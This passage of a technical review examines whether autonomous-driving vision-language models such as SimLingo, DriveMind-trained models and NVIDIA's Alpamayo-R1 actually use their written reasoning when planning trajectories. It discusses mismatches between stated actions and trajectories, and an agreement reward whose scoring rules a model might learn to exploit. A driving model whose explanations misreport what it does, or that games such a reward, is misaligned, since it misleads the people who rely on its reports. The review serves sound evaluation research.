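Where context lowers accuracy, it may well be because the model relies on answers that are wrong, so none of this shows that the model ignores its answers. A smaller experiment in CARLA tests more directly whether it uses them. Sima and colleagues trained the model on scenes without pedestrians, then tested it on frames where a pedestrian was crossing and the correct behaviour was to stop. It was right 4.6% of the time. With extra questions about pedestrians, this rose to 27.0%, and when the researchers replaced the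 model's answers with the true ones, it rose to 92.4%. The images and the model's weights stayed the same in this last step, so it was in effect a text replacement test, and it showed that the stated behaviour depended heavily on the text.

It is less clear that the model reasoned from the pedestrian's presence. One of the extra questions is what the vehicle should do about the pedestrian, and its answer goes into the context. The true answer is presumably to stop, in which case the model only had to repeat it. In one printed failure, the model detected the pedestrian by itself but still stated the wrong behaviour. The results also cover only the stated behaviour, so they don't show whether the trajectory would have stopped the car.

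### Answers without images

Correct answers are weak evidence of grounding if a model can produce them without seeing the road. Xie, Kong and colleagues tested this in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* with DriveBench, a benchmark they built from DriveLM scenes. They gave 12 VLMs a total of 20,498 questions under 17 conditions: clean images, 15 kinds of corruption such as fog or a failed camera, and no image at all. With no image, the models often still gave plausible answers and scored about as well as they did with clean images. The models acknowledged that images were corrupted only when the prompt asked about the corruption.

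Part of the explanation is that some answers are easy to guess. In DriveLM's multiple-choice questions about the car's next movement, about 78.6% of the correct answers are "going straight". DriveLM-Agent predicted steering with 80.6% accuracy when given all its answers as context. If the validation frames have a similar imbalance, the model barely beat guessing "going straight" every time. DriveBench uses a more balanced selection and leaves out questions that depend heavily on several frames, which a model with one image could only guess at.

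Xie and colleagues also argue that scoring answers by word overlap, or by GPT without a detailed rubric, doesn't reliably catch invented ones. "Slow down, there may be pedestrians at the crossing" is sensible advice at most crossings, so a lenient grader will give it credit whether or not the model detected one. DriveBench measures answers, not trajectories, so it can't show whether a model that answers without using the camera images would also drive without using them.

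### Training with and without reasoning

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested the trajectories and found that a model with no images could plan as well as one with images and written reasoning. Their corpus, DriveMind, has about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a dataset of recorded drives. Each prompt includes camera images and what they call textual priors: the car's current velocity, its positions and velocities over the past three seconds, and the next navigation target. The model learns to write a description of the scene, an analysis and a driving decision, followed by a three-second trajectory.

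GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote the reasoning for the training samples. It received the human driver's future trajectory along with accurate data on lanes, lights and nearby objects, and was instructed to write as if it were predicting. Like the BDD-X annotations, the reasoning is a rationalization of an action the writer already knew. Human reviewers checked about 5,000 samples and rejected two.

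DriveMind keeps its inputs separate, so Song and colleagues could train several copies of one VLM, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, and leave something out each time. They tested each copy on up to 200 scenarios of each of 14 types and scored it on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the model had in training and testing | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, images and all priors | 92.56 | 92.38 | 1.02 |
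| Images and all priors, no reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 1.02 |
| All priors, no images or reasoning | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.98 |
| Reasoning and images, no history | 82.82 | 87.93 | 2.08 |
| Reasoning and images, no history or current motion | 57.70 | 81.32 | 4.05 |
| Reasoning and images, no priors | 54.56 | 79.19 | 4.60 |

A model without images can drive this well because the car's recent motion already reflects the human driver's reaction to the scene. If the speed over the last three seconds was 8, 7, 6 and 5 m/s, the driver is braking for something, and a planner that continues the pattern will brake too, even with no information about the cause. In scenarios where the car waits for a pedestrian to cross, the model without images scored 90.8 open-loop, compared with 90.1 for the full model. Sima and colleagues had kept speed and history out of DriveLM-Agent because of this shortcut, and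 they tested DriveLM-Agent on frames where the driver's intention changes and past motion is less predictive.

Song and colleagues propose the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, which holds that training produces reasoning as a by-product while the trajectory comes mostly from the textual priors. A model that never learned to write reasoning plans no worse than one that did, which suggests that the trajectory doesn't need information from the reasoning. The pattern also held for a second VLM, LLaVA-1.6, which had an open-loop score of 92.2 with reasoning and images and 93.0 with neither. Reinforcement learning didn't help either. The reasoning model scored 92.3 after training with GRPO, which samples several outputs for one prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards.

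The large losses in the bottom half of the table support the hypothesis less than they seem to. Any planner needs to know the car's speed, which images from a single moment hardly show, so even a model that used its reasoning well would plan badly if it weren't given the speed.

The table also lacks a version with images but neither priors nor reasoning. That version would have shown whether reasoning helps when the model can't use the priors as a shortcut, which is where one would expect it to matter. The closest result is from OmniDrive, a different model that learned detection and planning as separate tasks and writes no reasoning before its plan. Without priors, it scored 57.3, slightly more than the reasoning model's 54.6. This does not support the idea that reasoning takes the place of missing priors, but the two models differ in too many ways to settle the question.

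*CORAL* (Shi, 2026), a Princeton senior thesis, found the same lack of benefit on Waymo recordings that emphasise rare and dangerous situations. Shi trained a smaller Qwen2.5-VL model with and without reasoning, then applied GRPO to both versions. Reasoning made training converge faster, but the final trajectory quality scores were 7.96 with reasoning and 7.97 without.

### Changing the text of one trained model

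All these comparisons are between models that were trained separately, and each model learns to plan as well as it can with what it has. A model trained without reasoning may plan well from its priors, while its counterpart reaches the same score by using the text it generates. Equal scores therefore don't show that the second model ignores its reasoning. Testing that would require replacing its reasoning with wrong text and checking whether the trajectory changes.

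A difference in scores would not settle the question either, because training on text improved ADAPT's speed predictions even though its control head never received the text.

Manalu and colleagues raise this objection against Song and colleagues, who they say never changed the text of a fixed model. The objection is right about the training comparisons. But the current version of Song and colleagues' paper, which Manalu and colleagues may not have seen, also reports a replacement test. Song and colleagues replaced the trained reasoning model's driving decision with an incompatible one from another scenario and let the model continue to the trajectory. The open-loop score fell from 92.56 to 92.39 and the closed-loop score from 92.38 to 92.17. Replacing the images with a contradictory scene made just as little difference.

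For this model, the test is better evidence of decoupling than any of the training comparisons, but the score is too coarse to rule out a moderate effect. At three seconds, a planned trajectory counts as a miss only if it is more than 6 m from the human driver's, and distance errors pass if they are below 8 m. Since the model's average final error is about 1 m, the false decision could move many endpoints by 2 or 3 m without lowering the score. Song and colleagues do not report how far the trajectories moved. The edit also left the scene description and analysis unchanged, so the model could still have used them.

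The attention measurements are more ambiguous than the researchers suggest. While the model writes the trajectory, 27% of its final-layer attention goes to the priors and 19% to the reasoning, but in the shallow and middle layers the reasoning gets more than the priors. Attention is also an unreliable guide to causal effect, as the BDD-X researchers conceded about their own attention maps.

In another test, Song and colleagues left the text unchanged and falsified the priors by adding a sideways component, equal to 10% of the car's speed, to the stated velocity. In 300 scenarios, the endpoint of the reasoning model's trajectory moved by 5.9 m on average, more than twice as far as the false velocity alone would have carried the car. In one case, where the car was stopped at a red light with pedestrians nearby, the model still generated correct reasoning that it should remain stopped, but its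 trajectory swerved to the side. This resembles the invented red-light case, except that the researchers caused the contradiction with a false input.

A planner should respond somewhat to its stated velocity, but the size of this response is harder to defend, and so is the contradiction with the text. Song and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by rewarding the model during reinforcement learning for mentioning the traffic lights, signs and road users that were really there. The model learned to mention over 70% of them on average, but the same false velocity still moved its endpoint by 5.8 m.

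## Wayve's LINGO models and SimLingo

Song and colleagues found that a model could plan well without using its own reasoning, because it could infer the right plan from the car's recent motion. Researchers at Wayve later addressed a closely related problem in SimLingo, a 2025 research model, by building training data in which the image alone isn't enough to predict the right trajectory. SimLingo's predecessors were LINGO-1 (September 2023), which produced only language, and LINGO-2 (April 2024), which produced both commentary and a driving path.

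### LINGO-1 and the question "Why did you slow down?"

Wayve trained LINGO-1 on data from expert drivers who commented on their driving as they drove. This is a better source of reasons than BDD-X, whose annotators had never been in the car. An expert who says "slowing for the cyclist" at least made the decision to slow down. (People can be wrong about their own reasons, and a driver who has to keep talking may mention whatever is easiest to put into words.)

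But LINGO-1 learned from this data what an expert would be likely to say about a piece of driving. Like any separate commentator, it had no access to the network that made the decisions. If two networks brake identically at a crossing for different reasons, LINGO-1 gets the same recording both times and has no basis for giving different explanations. Training it on more expert commentary wouldn't help, because the recording doesn't show why each network braked.

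Fortune (2023) nevertheless presented LINGO-1 as a way to explain to drivers how Wayve's AI is "thinking". Wayve claimed in its announcement that the model could explain the reasoning behind driving actions, and that its answers would help the company evaluate "the model's scene comprehension and reasoning". That second use is reasonable if "the model" means LINGO-1. If LINGO-1 fails to mention a cyclist when asked about hazards, it may well have missed the cyclist. But the driving network may have detected that cyclist, or missed one that LINGO-1 mentioned.

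### LINGO-2 on public roads

LINGO-2 combined language and driving in one model, which Wayve tested on public roads. IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary* reports that a vision model turns the camera images into tokens, the units that a language model processes. The language model takes these tokens, the car's current speed and its route, and produces a trajectory and a commentary. In the demonstration, the car followed a route, changed lanes, slowed for traffic and stopped at red lights.

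Wayve took LINGO-2's output as an indication that the model's explanations were aligned with its decisions. A demonstration of this kind is weak evidence, because even a commentator separate from the driving model, such as LINGO-1, would usually give the right reason for stopping at a red light. Better evidence would come from cases where the car does something odd, or where the obvious reason is not the real one.

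The article is ambiguous about whether LINGO-2 writes its commentary before or after it computes the trajectory. If the trajectory comes first, the words can't affect the manoeuvre they describe, although they could affect the next one if they stay in the model's context.

Wayve does not appear to have published an agreement rate or a text replacement test for LINGO-2. Ingenia's later, undated profile of the company, *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, reports that LINGO "can narrate its driving and answer questions" as it drives. The clearest later statement from Wayve's researchers, in the SimLingo paper, is more cautious. It warns that a model's answers may have nothing to do with its driving if researchers evaluate them only as language.

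### What LingoQA and Lingo-Judge measure

Wayve's best-known benchmark for driving language, *LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), has this limitation. It contains 419,900 question-answer pairs about 28,000 four-second clips, each with five frames. For one part of the training data, driving operators labelled events with notes such as "following lane, pedestrian on a zebra crossing, should stop", and GPT-3.5 expanded these into questions and answers. For the rest, annotators described three half-hour drives second by second, and GPT-4 wrote the questions and answers.

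The test set is much smaller, with 500 questions about 100 held-out clips. More than 20 in-house annotators wrote the questions and two reference answers for each. Some questions ask what the car is doing and why, but the annotators answered them by watching a clip, as the BDD-X annotators did.

Lingo-Judge, the benchmark's main metric, is a small text classifier. It takes the question, one human answer and the model's answer, and outputs a probability that the model's answer is correct. The score for a question is the higher of the two results:

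S = max(F(answer, reference₁), F(answer, reference₂))

Marcu and colleagues developed Lingo-Judge because BLEU and CIDEr penalise correct answers for unusual wording. On held-out answers, Lingo-Judge matched the human verdict 95% of the time. Across 17 models, its average scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.993 with human ratings, compared with 0.878 for CIDEr. It graded the whole test set in about 10 seconds, while GPT-4 took over 13 minutes and was slightly less accurate.

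A high correlation across models can hide large errors on one of them. People rated the model Fuyu at 17.7% on the test set, while Lingo-Judge rated it at 45.4%. Marcu and colleagues explain that long, incorrect answers can get high marks, and that they tuned Lingo-Judge to the style of their own annotators. Training on LingoQA also raises scores. A text-only model trained on it scored 38.8% without images, higher than the 33.6% that Wayve's baseline model scored with five frames but no LingoQA training. With that training, the baseline scored 60.8%. People scored 96.6%.

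Lingo-Judge has no access to the video and no trajectory to compare with the answer. Wayve's LingoQA baseline doesn't drive. If a model answers "I am stopping because the light is red", a high score means a person who watched the clip would probably accept the answer. Marcu and colleagues call the metric a truthfulness classifier, but it assesses the truth of statements about the scene and the recorded car. They acknowledge that they do not test driving decisions and suggest adding action prediction to the benchmark.

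Researchers still use the benchmark in its original form. *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (September 2026) evaluates a driving agent's memory on the same 500 questions, mainly with Lingo-Judge.

### Instructions that a model can ignore

In *SimLingo*, Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that outputs text describing a red light while accelerating the car. They argue that only testing whether a driving model's actions change in response to language can provide causal evidence that it understands language.

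SimLingo is a small vision-language model, with about a billion parameters, that drives in the CARLA simulator. It takes a front camera image, the current speed, a navigation target or command, and a text prompt. It writes its text first, then in one further pass computes a path with one point per metre and a set of future positions at 0.25-second intervals. Two simple controllers convert these into steering and acceleration. The text and the image are both part of the context for that last pass, so either can influence the trajectory.

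A straightforward way to teach such a model to follow instructions is to label recorded driving with instructions that match what the expert did, such as "slow down" where the expert slowed down. Renz and colleagues point out that the model can then ignore the instruction, because the image may already be enough to predict what the expert did. For example, the model could predict slowing down from a red light and a queue of stationary cars.

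Their solution, Action Dreaming, pairs one scene with several instructions and a different trajectory for each. Take the invented crossing from the start of this reference. Suppose that half the training samples pair the image with "keep your speed" and a trajectory that ends 32 m ahead, and half pair the same image with "stop" and a trajectory that ends at 16.8 m. A model that ignores the instruction has to predict the same endpoint in both cases, so its average endpoint error can't be lower than

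(32 − 16.8)/2 = 7.6 m

whatever it predicts. A model that uses the instruction can reduce the error to zero. The training loss now penalises the shortcut that recorded driving leaves open.

### Simulating several futures for one scene

Real drivers can't supply this data because each did only one thing at each moment. Renz and colleagues had 3.1 million samples from PDM-lite, a rule-based expert driver in CARLA, including the positions and speeds of nearby road users. A program uses these stored scenes to simulate what the car would have done under different instructions. It approximates the car's motion with a kinematic bicycle model, a standard simplification with one front and one rear wheel. Other road users move as they did in the recording, so a pedestrian keeps walking even if the simulated car speeds up towards them.

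The program also checks each future for collisions and records whether it would be safe. Many of the instructions are dangerous, such as driving onto a pavement, crossing a stop line or hitting a particular traffic cone or vehicle. When a marker in the prompt called the Dreamer flag is on, the model should output the requested trajectory, which is not executed, but when the flag is off, it should refuse unsafe instructions.

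Half of SimLingo's training samples come from these simulated futures, split evenly between flag on and flag off. The other half come from the expert's actual driving. Of those, 50% include a question to answer, 35% include a commentary to write, 7.5% have the correct commentary in the prompt, and 7.5% involve no language output. SimLingo therefore learned to write commentary on 17.5% of all samples and received a commentary as input on less than 4%.

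The test is open-loop and uses scenes from a virtual town that Renz and colleagues kept out of the instruction training. Each type of instruction has its own rule for success. In the table, v is the car's current speed.

| Instruction | How the program makes the alternative | What counts as success | Without Action Dreaming data | SimLingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | Same path, acceleration at a random value above 50% | Planned speeds rise with a slope above 0.05v | 56.45% | 92.45% |
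| Slow down | Same path, no acceleration, brake on | Planned speeds fall with a slope below −0.05v | 22.58% | 84.91% |
| Reach a given speed | Same path, random target from 0 to 35 m/s | Final speed within 20% of the target, or of the simulated car's final speed | 19.35% | 86.79% |
| Change lane | New path into another lane, pavement or parking lane | Path ends closer to the simulated endpoint than to the expert's | 3.23% | 83.02% |
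| Drive towards an object | New path and speed that reach the object | Path closer to the simulated one than to the expert's; if those two nearly coincide, path within 1 m and speed within 30% | 20.97% | 58.49% |
| Average | | | 24.52% | 81.13% |

The running text of *SimLingo* gives averages of 28.22% without the new data and 72.96% with it, which differ from those in the paper's table. The table is the better source because both of its averages follow exactly from its five columns. The figures in the text may come from an earlier version of the experiment.

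Renz and colleagues probably tried about 62 instructions of each type on the baseline and about 53 on SimLingo, since every success rate in each model's row matches a whole number of successes out of that total. If so, the two models didn't face exactly the same set. With 53 trials, a single success rate has a standard error of 4 to 7 percentage points. The average gain of 57 points is far too large to be noise, but small differences between types of instruction mean little.

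Some of the rules are lenient. If the two lanes are 3.5 m apart, a path that ends 1.8 m to the side counts as a lane change, although the car would be straddling the line. The baseline was trained only on CARLA's ordinary navigation commands, yet it succeeded at "speed up" more than half the time, presumably because the car was about to accelerate anyway in many of those scenes. The success rate for an instruction can therefore include cases where the car would have done the same thing without it. Lane changes are much less likely to happen by accident, and the baseline succeeded at only 3% of them.

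### A later model on the same test

In *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reused Action Dreaming for a model called LinkVLA. They divided the area around the car into 5,656 cells and added each cell to the model's vocabulary as an extra word, so that a trajectory became a sequence of tokens, like a sentence. They also trained the model in reverse, to produce the instruction from a trajectory.

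Wang and colleagues' baseline followed 70.1% of instructions, and their full model followed 87.2%. Reverse training accounted for about 5 points of this gain. These averages include a sixth category, stopping, and the baseline's average over SimLingo's five categories is about 72%. They don't name the baseline, but its closed-loop driving results are identical to SimLingo's published results. If the baseline is SimLingo, its five-category average in this second measurement was 9 points below the figure in SimLingo's published table and close to the 72.96% in the paper's running text.

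Reverse training is closer to reporting than obedience is, because the model learns to describe a trajectory it has been given. But when LinkVLA drives, it writes its commentary before it produces a trajectory, so it has no trajectory to describe yet. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly states a change to the left lane and then outputs a trajectory that stays in its lane. They measure obedience to instructions and compare the commentary with reference text, but they do not report how often this kind of mismatch occurs.

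### SimLingo's own commentary

SimLingo's commentary answers the prompt "What should the ego do next?", where "ego" is the usual term for the controlled car. A program writes the training labels from the simulator's data. Each label gives a route action, such as going round a construction site, then a speed action and the reason for it. The speed action is one of a few fixed phrases, including "Slow down" and "Increase your speed". The reason comes from the expert's speed controller, which calculates a target speed from the distance to a leading object such as a vehicle, pedestrian or traffic light. If that object is a pedestrian, the label may read "due to the pedestrian crossing in front of you".

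As with DriveLM's simulated data, the label can therefore include the real cause of the expert's decision. But that cause may be outside SimLingo's view, because the model has only a front camera. In one scenario, for example, the label is an instruction to give way to an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. In such frames, the model can at best learn to guess the cause from how the rest of the traffic behaves.

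Renz and colleagues tested the commentary on a balanced set with 190 types of answer. They scored it with SPICE and a version of DriveLM's GPT Score that uses GPT-4o as the grader and adds an instruction to rate content instead of sentence structure.

| Model | GPT Score | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 14.95 | 7.60 |
| InternVL2-2B | 20.53 | 9.04 |
| InternVL2-4B | 24.75 | 8.12 |
| SimLingo | 78.94 | 38.04 |

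The InternVL2 models are general vision-language models that were not trained on this task, and Renz and colleagues built SimLingo from the smallest of them. Some of SimLingo's advantage must come from having learned what the labels look like. The rest suggests that it had learned to recognise what the expert would do and why. As with DriveLM's answers, the model's own trajectory does not affect either score.

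Renz and colleagues do not report how often SimLingo's commentary matches the trajectory that follows it. They could have measured this by applying the Action Dreaming rules for slowing down and speeding up to each trajectory.

The SimLingo paper did test whether the commentary helps the model drive. It compared runs where the model wrote commentary first with runs where it didn't, using Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA. The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions, and the success rate is the share of routes that the car completed without an infraction.

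| Mode | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory only | 84.41 ± 1.76 | 64.84% ± 2.42 |
| Commentary, then trajectory | 85.07 ± 0.95 | 67.27% ± 2.11 |

Renz and colleagues describe the gain as small and not statistically significant. If the ± values are standard deviations over their three training runs, the 2.4-point difference in success rate has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Training on commentary made no clear difference either. A version with no language training had a driving score of 84.67, and one trained on commentary but not on questions or Action Dreaming had 84.55. Adding Action Dreaming to the other language tasks raised the score from 84.41 to 85.07. Renz and colleagues call this a slight improvement, but it is exactly as large as the difference in the table.

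Leaving out the commentary is a crude intervention on a trained model. Similar scores with and without it don't establish that the commentary has no effect on SimLingo's driving, for the same reasons as in Song and colleagues' experiments. Some of SimLingo's training samples also had no language output, so it could have learned one way of planning with commentary and another without it.

### Opposite instructions in the same scene

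Instructions affect SimLingo's driving in closed loop. When Renz and colleagues replaced its navigation targets with commands such as "turn right", the driving score was 86.08, within the normal variation. The model also interpreted commands in context. It moved into the left lane and stayed there when given "turn left" on a multi-lane road far from a junction, and it went straight on when told to turn right at a junction with no road to the right. It failed at a U-turn, which was not in its training data.

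*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a more demanding test. It runs each scene twice from the same starting conditions, each time with a different instruction. Both instructions are safe, but the car can't carry out both, such as turning left and going straight on. A car that always turns left would succeed in half of these runs but never complete a pair. The paired runs therefore distinguish a car that follows the instruction from one that happens to do what it says, which the Action Dreaming success rates don't do.

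There were 64 such pairs in CARLA, each in three wordings, for 384 runs per model. SimLingo succeeded in 30 runs (7.8%). It completed both halves of a pair in 2 of 192 cases (1.0%), and no model completed more. On reconstructed real roads, SimLingo completed one of 30 pairs, driving at 3–7 km/h when given that instruction and at 8–12 km/h when given the other. None of the other seven models completed a pair in that setting.

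The contrast with 81% is large, but the two tests differ in many ways. Action Dreaming tests about two and a half seconds of planned motion in familiar categories. In Language2Drive, the car must carry out the whole request on new maps, and the requests include parking in a numbered space and visiting two places in order. Whether the Dreamer flag is on could also matter.

Under looser criteria for each task, SimLingo met both requests in 35.9% of the CARLA pairs, the highest rate of any model. Many of the strict failures were probably incomplete manoeuvres rather than ignored instructions, although looser criteria may also pass a car that behaved much the same way under both requests. Results also varied with wording, as SimLingo carried out 15 of the 128 individual requests in at least one of three wordings but only 6 in all three.

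In a separate open-loop test, You and colleagues measured how much opposing requests changed the planned trajectory. The two reference trajectories for each scene differed by an average ADE of 3.96 m, but the plans of four driving models differed by only 0.18 to 0.36 m.

### Obeying an instruction and reporting an action

Action Dreaming shows that words in SimLingo's context can change its trajectory in the instructed direction, even against strong visual evidence. For example, the model plans to accelerate at a red light when instructed to. This does not show that the words SimLingo writes for itself guide its driving, or even that they describe it correctly.

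Renz and colleagues removed the shortcut for instructions but not for commentary. Each commentary sample pairs a label based on what the expert did with the expert's actual trajectory, and a model can predict both from the image. They argue that a model has no need to use an instruction in this same situation. No commentary sample pairs a red light with the text "Increase your speed" and a trajectory that follows the text.

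A model that used the text in its context only when the Dreamer flag was on could pass every Action Dreaming test. It could also write excellent commentary, since the commentary scores never involve the trajectory. But its commentary would not influence its driving. It would drive the same with and without commentary, and SimLingo's results can't be distinguished from that. SimLingo may not work this way, but the published experiments don't rule it out.

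SimLingo's commentary may still affect its driving, because instructions and commentary pass through the same language model on the way to the same trajectory output. A network that has learned to brake after "slow down" in a prompt may well brake after "Slow down" in its own text, and the few samples with the commentary already in the prompt could strengthen this tendency. One could test this by letting SimLingo write its commentary with the flag off, changing "Slow down" to "Increase your speed", and computing the trajectory again, with "Reduce your speed" as a paraphrase control. Renz and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

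SimLingo's failures to follow instructions in Language2Drive don't count against its commentary either. Its descriptions of its own driving could be accurate in every one of those runs, just as a bus driver who ignores her passengers' requests can still explain truthfully why she braked.

Instructions also leave out the cause of a manoeuvre, which is the part of the commentary that matters most for explanation. "Slow down due to the pedestrian crossing in front of you" gives a cause, but a model could act on "slow down" and ignore the rest. Testing whether the model uses the cause would require changing only that part of the sentence. If a red light stands 20 m beyond the pedestrian, replacing "the pedestrian" with "the red light" should move the planned stopping point forward, whereas a model that follows only "slow down" would stop in the same place.

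## Alpamayo-R1: stated causes checked against trajectories

SimLingo's labels could include the real cause of a manoeuvre because a program did the driving, whereas human drivers leave no record of their reasons. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model of the same name that learned from human driving, with labels meant to link each decision to something visible just before it. NVIDIA also rewarded a small version of the model when its text and trajectory agreed. In 2026, one group of researchers compared the public version's stated manoeuvres with its planned motion, and another degraded its camera images to see whether its text and trajectory changed together.

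### Labels that join a decision to its causes

Much of the commentary in earlier driving datasets was too vague to check. Advice to be cautious or a mention of "sunny weather" could accompany almost any trajectory. Some labels cited events from later in the video, which would not be in a model's input when it had to act. NVIDIA instead uses a format called chain of causation, in which each label combines a driving decision, its causes, and a sentence that joins them.

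The decision comes from a fixed list, with seven options for speed, such as yielding or following a lead vehicle, and eight for steering, such as turning or shifting within the lane. A label contains at most one speed option and one steering option. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) collected 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5, the next version, and none of them used the list's options for pulling over, briefly crossing a lane line to avoid an obstacle, or abandoning a manoeuvre.

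Human labellers work from a keyframe, usually half a second before the car's behaviour changes. They watch only the two seconds before the keyframe and mark possible causes. Then they watch the next six seconds, choose the first decision the driver made, and write a sentence that uses only the causes they marked. If a car brakes behind a stopped vehicle at a red light, labellers should preferably cite the stopped vehicle, because it is the more immediate cause.

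The full dataset has 700,000 video segments, too many to label by hand, so NVIDIA used general models such as GPT-5 to label most of them. These models also received the car's recorded trajectory. GPT-5 then graded a sample of 2,000, and the structured labels scored 132.8% higher for cause and effect than free-form text. GPT-5's role as both labeller and grader is a slight concern, but its verdicts matched people's 92% of the time.

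This format ties the stated decision to what the driver did, but the stated cause is still an observer's inference, as in BDD-X. The public model also receives less video history than the labellers did. Its model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025), specifies 0.4 seconds, so a label can include a cause that was visible only 1.5 seconds before the keyframe and is therefore missing from the model's input.

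### How the decoder reads the text

R1 processes one long sequence:

[images, past motion, reasoning, trajectory]

The language model processes the images and past motion, then writes the reasoning. A separate, smaller network, the action expert, then computes the trajectory from the language model's cache, which stores intermediate results for every image patch, past position and word so far. Both the text and the images can therefore affect the trajectory. Even the cached results for a word depend partly on the images, because the language model used the images when it processed that word.

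The action expert produces 64 pairs of numbers, an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second over 6.4 seconds. It uses flow matching, a relative of the diffusion methods behind image generators. In training, NVIDIA mixes the human driver's control sequence a with random noise ε:

aₜ = t·a + (1 − t)·ε

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the human's controls). The network learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the human's controls. When the model drives, it starts from fresh noise and takes small steps in the predicted direction, ten by default. Because the starting noise is random, the same images and text can produce different trajectories.

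As with SimLingo's commentary samples, nothing in this training makes the action expert use the text.

### Rewarding agreement

NVIDIA expected supervised training alone to leave contradictions between text and trajectory, so it added reinforcement learning with three kinds of reward. It used GRPO, which Song and colleagues also tried. For the reasoning reward, a large reasoning model compares R1's text with the reference label and grades it from 0 to 5. The trajectory reward penalizes distance from the human driver's path, collisions and jerky motion.

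A simple program computes the agreement reward. It converts the planned trajectory into a sequence of motion labels, such as "gentle decelerate", "stop" or "steer left", then parses the text for the intended behaviour and compares it with the labels by fixed rules. The reward is 1 if they match in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. If the text is "yield to the pedestrian" and the planned trajectory slows the car but also drifts into the next lane, the reward is 0. It is also 0 if the program can't parse the text into a known decision.

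In NVIDIA's version of GRPO, an output with reward rᵢ gets a training weight that depends on how far rᵢ is above r̄, the average for outputs from the same scene:

wᵢ = exp(βAᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βAⱼ),  with Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

Suppose that agreement is the only reward and β is 1. An output whose text and trajectory match then gets e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of one whose text and trajectory don't. NVIDIA tested combinations of rewards on a model with half a billion parameters:

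| Training | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Agreement | ADE (m) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 | 6.9% |
| With reasoning reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 | 5.8% |
| With reasoning and agreement rewards | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 | 6.2% |
| With reasoning, agreement and safety rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 | 3.7% |

The second row is good evidence against using text scores to measure agreement. Rewarding the model for text closer to the reference label raised its text score by 1.4 points, but agreement fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding the agreement reward raised agreement to 0.85, which is the 37% gain over supervised training that NVIDIA reports. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the supervised model's text described the car stopping and then accelerating, but in the planned trajectory the car stopped halfway and never moved off. After the extra training, the planned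 trajectory completed the whole sequence.

The gain is large, but the agreement score appears to come from the same rules as the reward, so it would not show whether the model had learned to exploit them. It is also unclear how much of the gain carries over to driving. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model using a version of the trajectory that the language model writes as 128 tokens, but in use the action expert produces the trajectory. NVIDIA's account doesn't specify which version it scored.

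Agreement can also increase without the trajectory depending on the text. Suppose that in some scene the text mentions braking in 70% of samples and the trajectory independently brakes in 70%. They match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If training raises both rates to 95%, that probability rises to 0.95² + 0.05² ≈ 0.91, even though the text still doesn't influence the trajectory.

### Which public models had this training

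The model that NVIDIA released in December 2025, later renamed Alpamayo 1, is about twenty times the size of the one in the table, with 8.2 billion parameters in the language model and 2.3 billion in the action expert. Its model card describes the reasoning labels and driving data but does not mention reinforcement learning. A user called dedarrow wrote on the model's Hugging Face page that, according to NVIDIA's GitHub FAQ, the release had only supervised training. dedarrow also reported that the text often contradicted the trajectory in simulation. For example, the path curved right when the text was "nudge left to pass parked car". The report is unverified, but it describes the kind of error that the agreement reward targets.

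NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5* (2026), the model card for the version released in March 2026, describes that model as "RL post-trained". NVIDIA describes Alpamayo 2 Super, a later model with 34 billion parameters, the same way. The phrase doesn't specify the rewards, so agreement may not have been one of them. Alpamayo 1.5 also has a newer language model than R1, which could explain any difference between the two.

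The 0.85 figure therefore comes from a small research model, while studies of the public R1 tested a larger model that apparently was never trained with the agreement reward. Their results are evidence about supervised training on chain-of-causation labels, but they can't show whether the reward works.

### Rules for "stop", "decelerate" and "turn"

In *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) ran the public R1 three times on each of 100 recorded clips, for 300 outputs. They searched the text of each output for keywords in ten categories of action, then applied rules to the trajectory.

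| Stated action | What the trajectory must do |
|---|---|
| Stop | End at a speed below 0.5 m/s |
| Decelerate | Have a speed change Δv below −1.0, with the threshold given in m/s² |
| Turn left or right | Move more than 1.0 m sideways in the stated direction |

Suppose R1 writes "stop for the red light" while the car is moving at 10 m/s, and that the trajectory brakes at a steady 1.2 m/s². The final speed is

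10 − 64 × 0.1 × 1.2 = 2.32 m/s

which is above 0.5 m/s, so the output fails. But a car that brakes at this rate stops after 10²/(2 × 1.2) ≈ 42 m. If the stop line is 42 m ahead, the plan carries out the text perfectly well, and the trajectory just ends two seconds too early to include the stop. If the text were "decelerate for the red light", the same trajectory would pass.

The rule also fails some trajectories that do stop. At a junction with stop signs on every approach, R1 wrote that the car would stop, then accelerate and continue straight. A trajectory that did all of this within 6.4 seconds would end well above 0.5 m/s, so the rule would judge that it didn't match the stated stop.

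The deceleration rule is ambiguous because Δv is a change in speed but its threshold is in units of acceleration. A car that slows from 10 to 7 m/s over the trajectory passes if the threshold applies to its change in speed (−3 m/s), but fails if it applies to its average acceleration (−0.47 m/s²).

The turn rule is lenient. Mayumu and colleagues describe 1.0 m as half a lane width, although many lanes are more than 3 m wide. A car following a gentle left-hand bend of 400 m radius moves about 2 m to the left over 40 m (40²/800), so the text "turn left" would pass even if the car stayed in its lane.

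Keyword matching can add errors before the rules apply. In "Slow down because the lead vehicle is stopping," the word "stopping" describes the other car.

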